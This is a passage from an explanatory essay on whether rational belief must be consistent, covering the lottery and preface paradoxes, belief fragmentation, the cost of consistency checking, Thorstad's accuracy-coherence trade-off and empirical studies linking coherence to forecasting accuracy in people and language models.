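If consistency is too strict, a weaker requirement might still rule out direct contradictions. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson propose one based on dominance. Easwaran's *Dr. Truthlove* (2015) explains it through an author who loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods. Her beliefs are defective if some alternative set would do at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one.

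When errors count for more than truths, this requirement forbids believing a claim and its negation. It also requires people to believe whatever follows from any one of their beliefs. Suppose someone believes that it will rain, but not that it will rain or snow. They would do at least as well if they believed the second claim instead of the first. Both claims are true if it rains and both are false if it neither rains nor snows, but only the second is true if it snows without raining.

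The requirement does not forbid all inconsistent sets of three or more beliefs. In a lottery with three tickets, someone who believes that each ticket will lose and that one will win has three true beliefs and one false one, and so scores 3 − w. Believing only that one will win scores 1, which is lower if w is below 2. If w is above 2, the smaller set dominates the inconsistent one.

Easwaran proved that a person's beliefs are safe, meaning that no alternative dominates them, if we can assign a nonzero probability to every possible case so that the person believes every claim with a probability above w/(1 + w) and no claim with a probability below it. A dominating set would have a higher expected score by those probabilities, and no set does. If w = 4, the threshold is 0.8, so Ben's beliefs about the 100 tickets are safe as long as he also believes the other claims above the threshold, such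 as that the winning number is not between 1 and 10. Rothschild's condition for avoiding a certain loss on bets is almost the same. So whether the goal is truth or successful action, people should avoid direct contradictions but may have larger inconsistent sets of beliefs.

Easwaran compares this with Kolodny's view that there is no separate norm of consistency. The requirement concerns how beliefs fit together, but it comes entirely from scoring each belief separately for truth, so it gives consistency no value apart from truth.

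The requirement is also weak. Someone can meet it by believing exactly the claims that would be true if ticket 7 won, because no other set of beliefs could do better if that ticket did win. These beliefs are consistent, but the person has no good reason to think ticket 7 will win. Easwaran allows that rationality may require more than this.

### Does everything follow from inconsistent beliefs?

Levi thought that inconsistent full beliefs were useless for deciding what to do, because every claim follows from them. If he is right, Ben's beliefs about the lottery are useless too.

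The usual answer is that he does not have to believe everything his beliefs jointly entail. He would need all 101 of them as premises to derive a contradiction, because any 100 of them are consistent. The more of them he combines, the less probable his conclusion becomes:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ticket 1 will lose | 0.99 |
| Tickets 1 to 10 will all lose | 0.90 |
| Tickets 1 to 50 will all lose | 0.50 |
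| All 100 tickets will lose | 0 |

Makinson calls conjunction a "lossy" rule and compares it to compressing a digital image, which is harmless if the original is sharp and the compression is not repeated too often. The probability that a conjunction is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that its parts are false. So if two premises are each 99% likely, their conjunction is at least 98% likely. If Ben believes only claims with a probability above 0.8, he can combine up to 19 of his beliefs about the tickets and still believe the result.

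Arguments with a few well-supported premises therefore still give good reason to believe their conclusions, while arguments with hundreds of uncertain premises may not. That seems right in Nadia's case, since her 300 claims together entail that her book contains no errors but are a poor reason to believe it.

Ryan finds it plausible that people are always justified in conjoining their justified beliefs. Someone at an airport may believe that they see a plane taking off, that they hear a loud noise, and that the noise is probably a plane. Combining these beliefs seems to strengthen the case for them. But these beliefs support one another, unlike claims about unrelated events in a history book.

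Giving up the principle has a practical drawback, because people have to notice when they are relying on too many beliefs at once. Suppose the prize is £50 and someone offers Ben all 100 tickets for £40. If he considers the tickets one at a time and treats each as certain to lose, he will think the whole set worthless and miss a guaranteed profit of £10. To avoid this mistake, he has to rely on his belief that one ticket will win, or on his credences.

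Suspending judgement can also do harm. Makinson imagines someone whose friend is spending far too much on lottery tickets. If that person has no view about whether any given ticket will lose, they may say nothing and vaguely hope that one wins.

### Are the beliefs about the tickets justified?

Ryan keeps the principle about conjunction and denies that anyone in Ben's position is justified in believing that a particular ticket will lose. Ben may believe that it will probably lose, but he knows that one of the tickets will win and has no way to tell which.

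Foley objects that this leads to scepticism. The evidence that a ticket will lose seems at least as strong as the evidence that there is still furniture in a room one has just left. If the evidence about the ticket is not strong enough for belief, hardly any evidence is.

Ryan replies that the cases differ because we normally have no reason to think the furniture will disappear. Suppose instead that a couple learn that one of them will throw all their furniture out of the window, without warning, on one of the next million days. They would not be justified in believing that the furniture will be safe on any particular day, even though this is as probable as a given ticket losing in the million-ticket lottery.

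If two honest colleagues both deny taking a missing book, and the owner then learns that one of them took it, the owner is no longer justified in believing either denial. Ryan's general principle is that someone who has good reason to believe each of several competing claims is not justified in believing any of them if they also have good reason to believe that at least one is false, or ought to suspend judgement about whether one is.

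Ryan also points out that most people agree Ben does not know that his ticket will lose, even if it does. In that case his belief is true, and he has not been misled in a way that would explain why it isn't knowledge, so Ryan concludes that it must lack justification. Foley, whom Littlejohn quotes, replies that knowledge has requirements that rational belief does not.

Ryan's treatment of the lottery is plausible, but it is hard to extend to the preface. If the claims in Nadia's book compete, she is not justified in believing any of them, and a reader who knows her record may not be either. The result would be much the same for a short book. Sixty independent claims, each 99% likely, have only about a 55% chance of all being true, which is a reason to suspend judgement about whether the book contains an error. If the claims do not compete because they concern unrelated events, Ryan's principle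 does not apply, and Nadia's inconsistent beliefs may all be justified. A defender of consistency would have to deny that she should believe her book contains an error.

### Must the author believe that there is an error?

The philosopher John Pollock denied that a person can reasonably hold beliefs that cannot all be true. According to Kvanvig's *Coherentism and Justified Inconsistent Beliefs*, Pollock thought an author could justifiably believe every claim in her book and also believe that books of that kind generally contain errors. But he thought she could not justifiably infer that her own book contains any, because her belief that all its claims are true defeats the inference.

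Kvanvig objects that this leaves too little room for humility. A completely arrogant author could also believe that such books generally contain errors, while thinking her own was an exception. Nadia, unlike this author, thinks that she herself has made mistakes. Each of Nadia's claims is well supported on its own, but if the claims are independent, her evidence makes it only 5% likely that all of them are true, which also counts against Pollock.

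Littlejohn gives an example that does not rely on the inference. Suppose 100 trusted relatives each send you a letter reporting a different death. You are 95% confident of each report, so you expect about five to be mistaken. It still seems reasonable to believe each report and to grieve. Then a reliable source tells you that exactly one letter is wrong. You now know that your beliefs cannot all be true, but your confidence in each letter should rise to 99%.

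Someone who insists on consistency has to say that you could reasonably believe all the letters before you received this good news about them, but not afterwards. That is hard to accept, because the news makes every individual letter more credible. It also removes any doubt that at least one letter is wrong, but if the letters are independent, you should already have been more than 99% confident of that.

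The philosopher Martin Smith defends consistency by comparing belief to criminal conviction. Suppose 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that one of them paid. Convicting all 100 would amount to deliberately convicting an innocent person, even though nobody knows who it is. Smith thinks that believing every claim in a set we know contains an error is, similarly, too much like believing something we know to be false.

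Littlejohn replies that we should consider each belief separately, and that information about the whole collection matters only if it changes how likely a particular belief is to be true. The scores support this reply, at least for someone who cares only about truth. If you know which letter is wrong, giving up your belief in it is certain to improve your score, but if you know only that one of them is wrong, any particular belief you give up is 99% likely to be true.

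### Is high probability enough for belief?

We could also keep the requirement of consistency if belief required something other than high probability. In *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, Douven and Williamson (2006) argue that a broad class of proposals that keep the link with probability but make an exception for lotteries reduce to the claim that a probability of 1 is enough for belief.

But almost any uncertain belief belongs to a set like Ben's. Suppose it is 99% likely that the museum opens on Mondays. For each of the 100 tickets, the claim "the museum opens on Mondays and this ticket wins" is more than 99% likely to be false. Denying all 100 of these claims is inconsistent with believing that the museum opens on Mondays and that one ticket wins. A rule against believing anything that belongs to an inconsistent set of highly probable claims would therefore forbid believing that the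 museum opens on Mondays. Ryan could reply that the museum's opening hours do not compete with lottery results, but that would require an account of competition that goes beyond logic and probability.

There are independent reasons to think that belief requires more than high probability. Littlejohn imagines that all but one of the prisoners in a yard attacked a guard, and that Uncle Vic was in the yard. If there were enough prisoners, Vic's guilt would be more probable on these numbers than on a letter from Aunt Agnes saying she saw him do it. Yet it seems reasonable to blame Vic on the basis of the letter, but not on the basis of the numbers alone. Littlejohn concludes that one important kind of belief, the kind that makes responses such as blame and grief reasonable, cannot rest on statistics alone.

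Smith attributes the difference to whether an error would need an explanation. If Agnes's letter is false, something must explain why, such as her lying or mistaking someone else for Vic. If Vic turns out to be the innocent prisoner, no such explanation is needed, because one of the prisoners had to be innocent. On this view, evidence justifies a belief only if the belief is true in all the most normal situations that fit the evidence. The beliefs it justifies are therefore always consistent, because they are all true together in those situations.

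This account handles the lottery well, since any ticket could win without anything abnormal happening. It is less convincing about the letters. After the reliable source says that one of them is wrong, every situation that fits your evidence contains one mistaken letter, and none seems more normal than the others. Smith's account would then imply that you are not justified in believing any of the letters, although each has become more likely to be true.

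Littlejohn keeps the point about statistics without requiring consistency. He holds that a belief is rational if it is likely enough to be knowledge. Ben cannot know that a particular ticket will lose, so he should not believe it. But you may well know what most of the letters say, so you can keep all your beliefs about what they say. On this view, the preface is still an example of rational inconsistency, but the lottery is not.

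Kvanvig distinguishes ordinary justification, which can support inconsistent beliefs, from a stronger kind that requires consistency and puts a person in a position to know. Someone with this stronger justification can conclude that any evidence further investigation turned up against their belief would be misleading. Ben cannot conclude this, because tomorrow's newspaper might correctly report that his ticket has won.

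This standard is harder to apply to Nadia. Another visit to the archive might reveal a real mistake in any of her claims, so she seems to lack the stronger justification for any of the 300. But if nobody could know anything from a long book whose author expects a few errors, people could learn little from libraries. If she does have the stronger justification for each claim, it is unclear why she could not also have it for her belief that the book contains an error, given enough evidence from readers. Everything she knows is true, so it must be consistent, but she cannot tell which of her beliefs are knowledge.

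## Contradictory beliefs in minds with limited memory and time

Nadia knows that her beliefs cannot all be true. More often, people have contradictory beliefs without noticing, because they never think of them at the same time. The philosopher David Lewis gave an example of his own in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. At least one belief had to be false, but he did not go on to believe everything that followed from them.

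### How beliefs can be stored apart

Lewis explained this by fragmentation, meaning that his beliefs were stored in separate sets that he used on different occasions. Both fragments included the belief that the street and the railway were parallel, but one also included the belief that the street ran east to west, and the other that the railway ran north to south. Each fragment was consistent, and he never used both at once, so he never believed that all three claims were true together. When he finally combined them, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly north-east to south-west. Of his three original beliefs, only the belief that they were parallel was true.

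Robert Stalnaker needed fragmentation for a different reason. On his theory, a state of belief is the set of possibilities that a person has not ruled out, and the person believes whatever is true in all of them. Someone with a single belief state could not have contradictory beliefs without ruling out every possibility, and would automatically believe everything that followed from their beliefs. Real people do contradict themselves and miss consequences of what they believe, so Stalnaker proposed that a person can have several belief states, which guide behaviour in different situations.

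*Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* (Johnston 2022) explains how other philosophers have connected contradictory beliefs with action and memory. Andy Egan finds it hard to see how one action could reflect two contradictory beliefs, but easy to imagine someone acting on each at different times. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo think that what a person believes depends on how they are prompted. In their example, Jack can say that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 2H when asked who she is, but has no answer when asked who lives in 2H. It would be too simple to say either that he has this belief or that he lacks it.

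Seth Yalcin compares a fragmented mind to an atlas, in which two maps can disagree and both still be usable. Fragmentation also explains why Levi's worry about inconsistent beliefs rarely comes true. If people draw conclusions from only one consistent fragment at a time, a contradiction between fragments does not commit them to believing that the concert hall is on the Moon.

### When fragments do harm

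Lewis's beliefs did no harm as long as each decision needed only one fragment. For example, he could walk along Nassau Street without thinking about the railway. Some contradictions may never matter. Johnston imagines picking up inconsistent beliefs about welding from a lecture and never thinking about welding again.

Problems arise when one decision draws on both fragments. If Lewis had told a visitor to walk north beside the railway until it ran alongside Nassau Street, and then to continue east along the street without turning, nobody could have followed the directions. In a real case that Johnston retells, the philosopher Tamar Gendler borrowed money from a friend at a conference because she had forgotten her wallet, and then looked for her wallet to put the money in.

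Keeping fragments apart does not always prevent such failures. Tom never relied on both of his beliefs about the last train at once, but his arrangements still conflicted. People who plan ahead often make related decisions hours or weeks apart, and may use a different fragment each time.

### What critics of fragmentation say

Aaron Norby argues that fragmentation explains very little. Even if Lewis acts on whichever fragment is active, we still cannot predict which way he will point when someone asks about the railway. Psychologists often say that people use different information on different occasions because the subject matter differs, but Lewis's fragments were about the same street and railway. Johnston agrees that the theory has this gap but thinks research on memory might fill it. Elga and Rayo's version seems the easiest to test, because researchers can vary a question and record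 the answers.

Johnston objects that people sometimes use conflicting fragments together, and are right to do so. Her main example, from Berislav Marušić, is a smoker who has just resolved to quit for the fourth time. If they judge themselves by their record, as they would anyone else, they should expect to smoke again. But they also have to see themselves as able to keep the resolution, and Johnston thinks that nobody can really plan to do something without believing they will do it.

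The smoker needs to decide whether to throw away their cigarettes and whether to promise their family that they have quit. If they believe only that they will fail, resolving to quit seems pointless. If they believe only that they will succeed, they ignore their record, and if they believe neither, they have no basis for deciding. Johnston concludes that they should hold and use both beliefs. Making the two beliefs consistent would mean giving up something valuable, either an honest view of their habits or their sense of control over them. By contrast, she regards a mix-up about a street as a plain mistake, even if it is not worth correcting.

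The smoker may not need contradictory beliefs. They could have a credence of 0.7 that they will smoke again and still intend to quit. That credence would give them good reason to promise only to try, and to throw away the cigarettes, since having them in the house makes a relapse more likely. As Bratman pointed out, people can also plan on an assumption they do not believe. Johnston's example is more convincing if intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, but many philosophers deny that it does.

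### The cost of checking

People could avoid these problems by finding and removing their contradictions, but the search would take a long time. Someone with 3,000 beliefs has 4,498,500 pairs to compare. At one pair per second, without sleep, this takes 52 days.

Comparing pairs would not have helped Lewis, because any two of his three beliefs could be true together. To find inconsistencies like his, a person with 3,000 beliefs would have to check about 4.5 billion groups of three, which would take 142 years at the same speed. To find the inconsistency among the seven beliefs about the die, they would have to check more than 10²⁰ groups of seven. Checking each new belief as it arrives is easier but still slow. Comparing it with each of 3,000 old beliefs takes 50 minutes, and comparing it with every pair of them takes another 52 days.

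Another method is to check directly whether all the beliefs could be true together. A truth table does this by listing every combination of truth and falsity for the basic claims, so each additional claim doubles the number of rows. Christopher Cherniak, in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), imagined a computer that could check a row in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it had run since the Big Bang, which Cherniak put at 20 billion years ago, it could not have finished the table for 138 logically independent propositions. That table has 2¹³⁸ rows, about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, and the computer would have checked at most about half of them. Using the current estimate of 13.8 billion years lowers the limit by only about one proposition.

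Cherniak concluded that rationality requires people to remove some inconsistencies from their beliefs but cannot require them to remove every one. Someone who never removed any would hardly count as having beliefs.

### Is the problem intractable?

Cherniak's figures show that truth tables are slow, but not that every method is. Whether a fast method exists depends on P versus NP, the open question in computer science of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. Similarly, it may be hard to find a combination of true and false basic claims that makes all of a person's beliefs true, but it is easy to check whether a given combination does. Computer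 scientists have known since the 1970s that a fast general method for finding such combinations would give fast methods for every problem whose solutions can be quickly checked. A method counts as "fast" here if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

According to Basu and Sabin, the question was still open on 28 November 2026, so no one had proved the problem intractable. Most computer scientists expect that no fast method exists, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the probability of this at 96%. But a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has turned out to be false. It held that in the hardest cases the time must grow exponentially with the number of basic claims. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method, found by an AI model, whose time grows more slowly than that. OpenAI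 announced a similar result at about the same time.

These discoveries do not make it easier to check one's beliefs. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory. But existing programs often solve problems with far more than 138 basic claims, because most practical problems are much easier than the hardest ones.

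Truth tables also don't cover beliefs whose logic depends on words such as "every" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide in every case whether a set of such beliefs is consistent.

For people, the main difficulty may be memory. They have no list of their beliefs to check, and if two beliefs conflict because they belong to different fragments, the person is unlikely to recall them together. A fast method for checking consistency would not change this.

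### Judging which city is larger

Thorstad (2024), in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, argues that people often should not be as consistent as their memory and time allow, because the methods that give the most accurate judgements can differ from those that give the most coherent ones.

Suppose someone has to judge which of two cities is larger. They know some cues, such as whether each city has an airport or is a national capital, and they rank these cues by how reliably each one identifies the larger city. A popular rule of thumb, "take the best", is to go down the list and choose the city that does better on the first cue that separates them. The rule is quick and often accurate, but it lets one cue outweigh all those below it. A natural improvement is to continue down the list until one city is ahead by two cues.

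Thorstad applies this method to three cities and five cues, where a higher score suggests a larger city:

| Cue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

- **A and B:** They tie on cue 1, and B wins cue 2. A wins the other three, which puts it two ahead, so A is judged larger.
- **B and C:** C wins cue 1, and B wins cues 2, 3 and 4, which puts it two ahead, so B is judged larger.
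- **A and C:** C wins cues 1 and 2, so the count stops there and C is judged larger. The person never looks at the three cues that favour A.

The person has now judged city A larger than city B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. The first two judgements obviously imply that A is larger than C, which contradicts the third.

Here are the results of three methods:

| Cities compared | Take the best | Stop at a lead of two | Count all five cues |
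|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | A | A |
| B and C | C | B | B |
| A and C | C | C | A |

The take-the-best heuristic gives a consistent ranking, with C largest and A smallest, but counting every cue reverses it. If the full count is right, the heuristic's consistent judgements are all wrong, while two of the three circular judgements are right.

Counting every cue would avoid the circle in this case, but people often lack the time or information to do so. In some other cases, counting every cue would still produce a circle. If one cue ranks the cities A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two cues to one.

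The example shows that a method can become more accurate and less coherent at the same time, but not how often this happens. Thorstad gives an indirect reason to expect the improved method to be more accurate. As the method requires a larger lead, it comes closer to counting all the cues, and counting all the cues predicts about as well as more sophisticated statistics in many settings. Thorstad also accepts that simple methods sometimes beat complicated ones, and in those cases there may be no trade-off between accuracy and coherence.

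### Using more than one strategy

People also risk incoherence by using different strategies for the same question. No rule of thumb works everywhere, so it helps to have several, but they may give different answers.

In Thorstad's example, you buy cereal every week for your Aunt Edna. The first time, you think carefully and judge that she would prefer Mighty Muesli to Good Granola. After that you rely on memory, while the boxes of muesli get smaller and more expensive. Months later you think it through again and judge that she would prefer the granola. Neither the cereals nor your aunt has changed since the previous week, when you judged that she would prefer the muesli.

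You could have avoided this by applying the same quick rule every week, such as always choosing the higher-quality cereal. Your judgements would then have been consistent, but you would have kept buying what had become the worse choice.

This example is weaker than the one about cities, because your two judgements come a week apart. As Johnston points out, someone who says that lichen is a moss and later denies it may just have changed their mind. Thorstad replies that you had no new evidence about the cereals that week. But that shows only that last week's judgement was out of date. You have inconsistent beliefs only if you still hold it, perhaps in another fragment that you use when you write your shopping list. You can easily hold all three judgements about cities at once.

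*Accuracy and Coherence* (Thorstad 2022), a short summary of the argument, suggests that it helps explain why humans are less coherent than other animals. Humans use more complicated methods, which give them more ways to contradict themselves. The simplest organisms are the least prone to incoherence, since nobody has credibly documented it in plants.

### Why this does not contradict the accuracy results

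De Bona and Staffel showed that incoherent credences can always be made more coherent in a way that is certain to make them more accurate. This may seem to rule out any conflict between coherence and accuracy.

Thorstad answers that such results compare finished sets of credences and leave out how people arrive at them. To get rid of an incoherence, a person has to find it first or use a method that would have prevented it, and a different method would change their other judgements too. Someone who had compared 100 cities in pairs would have to check 161,700 groups of three to find every circle. They could avoid all circles by returning to the take-the-best heuristic, but they might then get more of the 4,950 comparisons wrong.

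### Does the trade-off excuse people or change the norm?

A defender of consistency might say that people who lack the time and memory to keep their beliefs consistent still break a good norm, but are excused for doing so. Similarly, a driver who misses a stop sign hidden behind a branch has broken the rule but is not to blame.

This describes Lewis's mistake well, but not the judgements about cities. The person comparing cities could be consistent by using the take-the-best heuristic, but if that would make their judgements less accurate overall, it is hard to see why they should. They chose the better method, so they have done nothing wrong that we should forgive. If Thorstad is right about how often this happens, there is no general norm requiring people to be as coherent as they can.

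Philosophers who disagree about why coherence matters usually agree that a thinker without limits would be coherent. They dispute only whether coherence is a basic requirement or a result of following the evidence. Thorstad points out that, for limited thinkers, they also disagree about whether coherence is required at all.

The argument still allows a narrower norm, that people should re-examine their beliefs when they notice a conflict among them. Suppose the person notices that their judgements about the three cities go in a circle. They were right to use the method, but it does not follow that they should keep all three judgements. They now know that at least one is false, and they can look at the cues they skipped when they compared A with C. A concern for truth explains why they should, since the circle shows them where to look for an error. When Lewis noticed the conflict in his own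 beliefs, he corrected two of them.

The trade-off does not show that consistency is only a means to something else. People give up time with friends for work, but friendship may still be valuable for its own sake. Consistency could likewise have final value and still be worth sacrificing when keeping it would reduce accuracy too much. Its defenders could also say that structural rationality requires coherence even when people ought, all things considered, to use a method that makes them less coherent. But Thorstad notes that someone who falls short of this requirement may then deserve praise.

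The trade-off is easier to explain if consistency is only a means to accuracy, because people should then pursue it only as far as it makes their beliefs more accurate. This leaves open whether accuracy is valuable only as a means to their goals. Those who think consistency has final value face the harder question of how many correct judgements about cities a person should be willing to give up to avoid one circle. Thorstad doubts there is an easy way to decide.

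## What studies find about inconsistency, accuracy and cost

Neither Thorstad's examples nor the results about scoring rules settle whether coherent people tend to be more accurate than incoherent ones. To find out, researchers have to measure coherence and accuracy in the same people. They also need to measure how much inconsistency harms people in practice.

### Economists and prostate cancer

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, looked for a link between consistency and accuracy among people with unusually good training in statistics. At the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, an interviewer questioned 133 people, 123 of them economists, about prostate cancer and the PSA test, a blood test that doctors use to screen for it.

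To test consistency, the interviewer told each man that 5% of men in their fifties without symptoms test positive and that 2.5% have cancer. The interviewer then asked how likely a man with a positive test is to have cancer, and how likely a man with cancer is to test positive. By Bayes' rule, which connects the two probabilities, the first answer should be half the second, however many cancers the test detects. Out of 1,000 such men, 50 test positive and 25 have cancer, so if the test detects 20 of the cancers, the answers should be 40% (20 of 50) and 80% (20 of 25).

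Respondents needed no medical knowledge to pass this test, and 24 of the 133 met the condition exactly. Another 36 said that a man with a positive result was more than 50% likely to have cancer, which is impossible given the figures they had just heard.

The researchers measured accuracy with different questions. They asked how likely an American man is to be diagnosed with prostate cancer in his lifetime, and how likely he is to die of it. The published figures were 17.7% and 2.8%, and the average answers were 27% and 6%.

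Among the 125 men in the main analysis, inconsistency and inaccuracy had almost no linear relationship (a correlation of −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1). If anything, the 24 consistent men were less accurate. Their estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5, compared with about 2.5 for the other 101, though this difference could be due to chance. The two least accurate men in the survey were perfectly consistent. The gap was clearer between the 36 most consistent men and the 34 least consistent, but the researchers made several overlapping comparisons of this kind, which made it more likely that one would show a clear gap by chance.

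Berg and colleagues calculate that the sample had a 97% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of one third. The sample size also implies a 95% confidence interval for the correlation from about −0.22 to 0.13, so any tendency for the inconsistent men to be less accurate was probably weak.

But the test of consistency was narrow. A man can see that one answer must be half the other by doing arithmetic with numbers he has just heard, but this doesn't tell him how many Americans die of prostate cancer. The scoring-rule arguments therefore give no reason to expect a link between the two measures. The survey would also have missed other kinds of incoherence, such as thinking that dying of prostate cancer is more likely than getting it.

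Earlier experiments by Wright and colleagues, in the 1980s and 1990s, also found no consistent link. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (2023), Collins, Mandel and colleagues argue that those experiments had too few participants and measured incoherence poorly, letting errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a person's credences in a claim and its negation added up to 1.2 on one question and 0.8 on the next, the average would be 1, and the person would seem perfectly coherent.

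### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasters provide a broader test of accuracy, because they make many predictions that turn out right or wrong. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored four tournaments in which thousands of people forecast world events. Each year, the organisers named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". In *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017), Mellers, Baker and colleagues gave some of these people problems whose answers follow from the laws of probability.

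In one problem, Fred chooses one of two jars at random and takes out a plain cookie without looking. The first jar holds 30 plain cookies and 10 chocolate-chip ones, and the second holds 20 of each. The probability that he chose the first jar is 60%, because it contains 30 of the 50 plain cookies and the jars are equally full. The table gives the percentage of each group who came within one percentage point of the right answer:

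| Problem | 67 superforecasters | 90 other forecasters | 186 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie jars | 55 | 28 | 28 |
| Test for cracked engine parts | 46 | 19 | 6 |
| Die and two urns | 34 | 13 | 5 |
| Breast cancer screening | 40 | 18 | 11 |
| HIV test | 78 | 49 | 44 |

On average, superforecasters solved about half of these problems and the other forecasters about a quarter. Superforecasters who got a problem wrong were usually about as far off as other people who got it wrong.

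The gap was smaller in an earlier survey with different tasks. When asked to choose two pieces of evidence that would help identify an attacker, 41% of superforecasters chose a useful pair, compared with 36% of other forecasters and 32% of students, but these differences could be due to chance.

The groups also differed in ways other than accuracy. Superforecasters worked in teams, and some had studied probability. The other forecasters in this study had worked alone, and the organisers hadn't trained them in probability. Solving textbook problems also isn't the same as having coherent beliefs about world politics.

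In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) introduced the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire meant to measure how well people understand and apply the laws of probability. In three forecasting tournaments, people who scored higher on the scale made more accurate forecasts. The scale also predicted accuracy better than any other personal or demographic measure the researchers collected.

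In an earlier report on the scale, Ho and Budescu (2020) found a correlation of −0.41 between coherence score and forecast error among 243 users of the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open. Differences in score therefore accounted for about 17% of the variation in error.

This link is much stronger than any that the survey of economists suggests, but the two results are compatible. The survey used a single ratio, while the scale covers many rules. Forecasting also draws on the skills that the scale measures, whereas remembering a death rate doesn't require them. For example, a forecaster should put the chance that a government will fall by June no higher than the chance that it will fall by December, and noticing a conflict between the two estimates may improve both.

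### Does general ability explain the link?

Intelligence might make people both more coherent and more accurate, without coherence itself improving accuracy. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of two seasons of a forecasting tournament, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) found that intelligence predicts accuracy. But intelligence seems only modestly related to both accuracy and coherence. Mellers and colleagues report a correlation of 0.23 between intelligence and accuracy among tournament forecasters. They also cite a study of college students in which the average correlation between intelligence and coherence was 0.28.

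If coherence and accuracy were connected only through intelligence, we would expect their correlation to be the product of these figures, or about 0.06. Ho and Budescu found a correlation more than six times as large. This calculation is rough, because the figures come from different groups and intelligence tests are imperfect. But even if intelligence's correlations with coherence and accuracy were both really 0.5, the product would be only 0.25.

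*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which describes a one-hour test of forecasting ability, gives more direct evidence. Forecasters were more accurate if they were good at Bayesian reasoning and took account of base rates (how common things are in general). Both skills still predicted accuracy after the researchers controlled for standard measures of intelligence.

General ability therefore probably explains only part of the link. Effort could explain some of the rest, since someone who takes care over a questionnaire may also take care over forecasts. Training could too, if it makes people better at both.

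### Giving coherent people more weight

In another kind of experiment, researchers use coherence to decide whose answers to trust. Collins and colleagues reanalysed data from 58 students who had judged statements on 60 topics. For the Moon landing, for instance, the students gave probabilities that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one of the two. The first two probabilities should add up to the third.

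Suppose Paula is certain it was Armstrong and answers 1, 0 and 1. Omar is unsure and answers 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. The researchers' method first replaces Omar's answers with the nearest coherent ones, which are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. It then gives him less weight the further his answers had to move. On one version of the formula, his weight is about 18% of Paula's. The weighted average probability for Armstrong is 0.92, whereas a simple average of the adjusted answers would be 0.75.

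This kind of weighting reduced a group's average error by at most 21.4%. In a second set of experiments, 2,858 people used statistics about two species of turtle to work out further probabilities, and the largest reduction was 38.0%. Both figures come from the best of many combinations of formula and group size, so most combinations did less well.

In *Developing and Validating a Method of Coherence-Based Judgment Aggregation*, Ho used scores on the Coherence Forecasting Scale to choose whose forecasts to combine. In two samples, combining only the most coherent forecasters' predictions worked better than other methods based on test scores. But a statistical method that ignored individual differences did best.

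### A cause of accuracy or a sign of it?

Collins and colleagues think coherence can accompany accuracy for two reasons. In the turtle experiments, people could reach the right answers by applying the laws of probability, so coherence was a cause of accuracy. On general-knowledge questions, it was mainly a sign of accuracy. Paula's answers are coherent because she knows who was first on the Moon, and true beliefs are always consistent.

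Making Omar's answers coherent reduces his total Brier penalty from 0.53 to 0.50, as the scoring-rule results guarantee. But it lowers his credence in Armstrong from 0.6 to 0.5, so he becomes less confident in the right answer to the question that matters most. He would have to learn who was first on the Moon to become much more accurate.

The experiments support this explanation. Coherence was a better guide to accuracy when about 60 other questions separated the related statements. Students who judged the statements one after another could make the numbers add up without knowing the answer. This was much harder with a long gap, and those who managed it were more likely to know the facts.

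Coherence on one general-knowledge topic was also a poor predictor of accuracy on another. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, accuracy improved only slightly, and hardly at all if the students had judged related statements together. Coherence on one set of questions was a better predictor of accuracy on another in the turtle experiments, where the same skill helped with every question.

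Coherence can also be a misleading sign of accuracy. Four people in the turtle experiments answered 50% to everything. Their answers were perfectly coherent, so they received full weight, but their average error was about 25 percentage points. Larger groups were more likely to include one of them, so the formulas that favoured coherent people most strongly did worse in some groups of 100 than in groups of 25. Someone certain that Aldrin was first on the Moon would cause the same problem. If he joined Paula and Omar, the weighted average for Armstrong would fall to 0.50, no better than a simple average.

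People may often be coherent because they already know the facts. If so, others cannot expect to become equally accurate by making their beliefs consistent. This possibility limits what the correlations between coherence and accuracy can show about the value of consistency.

### Forecasts by language models

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can ask them thousands of related questions and adjust the answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts, much as in a Dutch book. This measure correlated with the models' Brier penalties at 0.62 on 242 questions from forecasting sites and at 0.49 on 1,000 questions based on news reports. The models' errors on a general knowledge test correlated with the same penalties at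 0.55 and 0.38, so general ability may explain part of the link. Adjusting one model's forecasts to pass particular consistency checks did not reliably make them more accurate.

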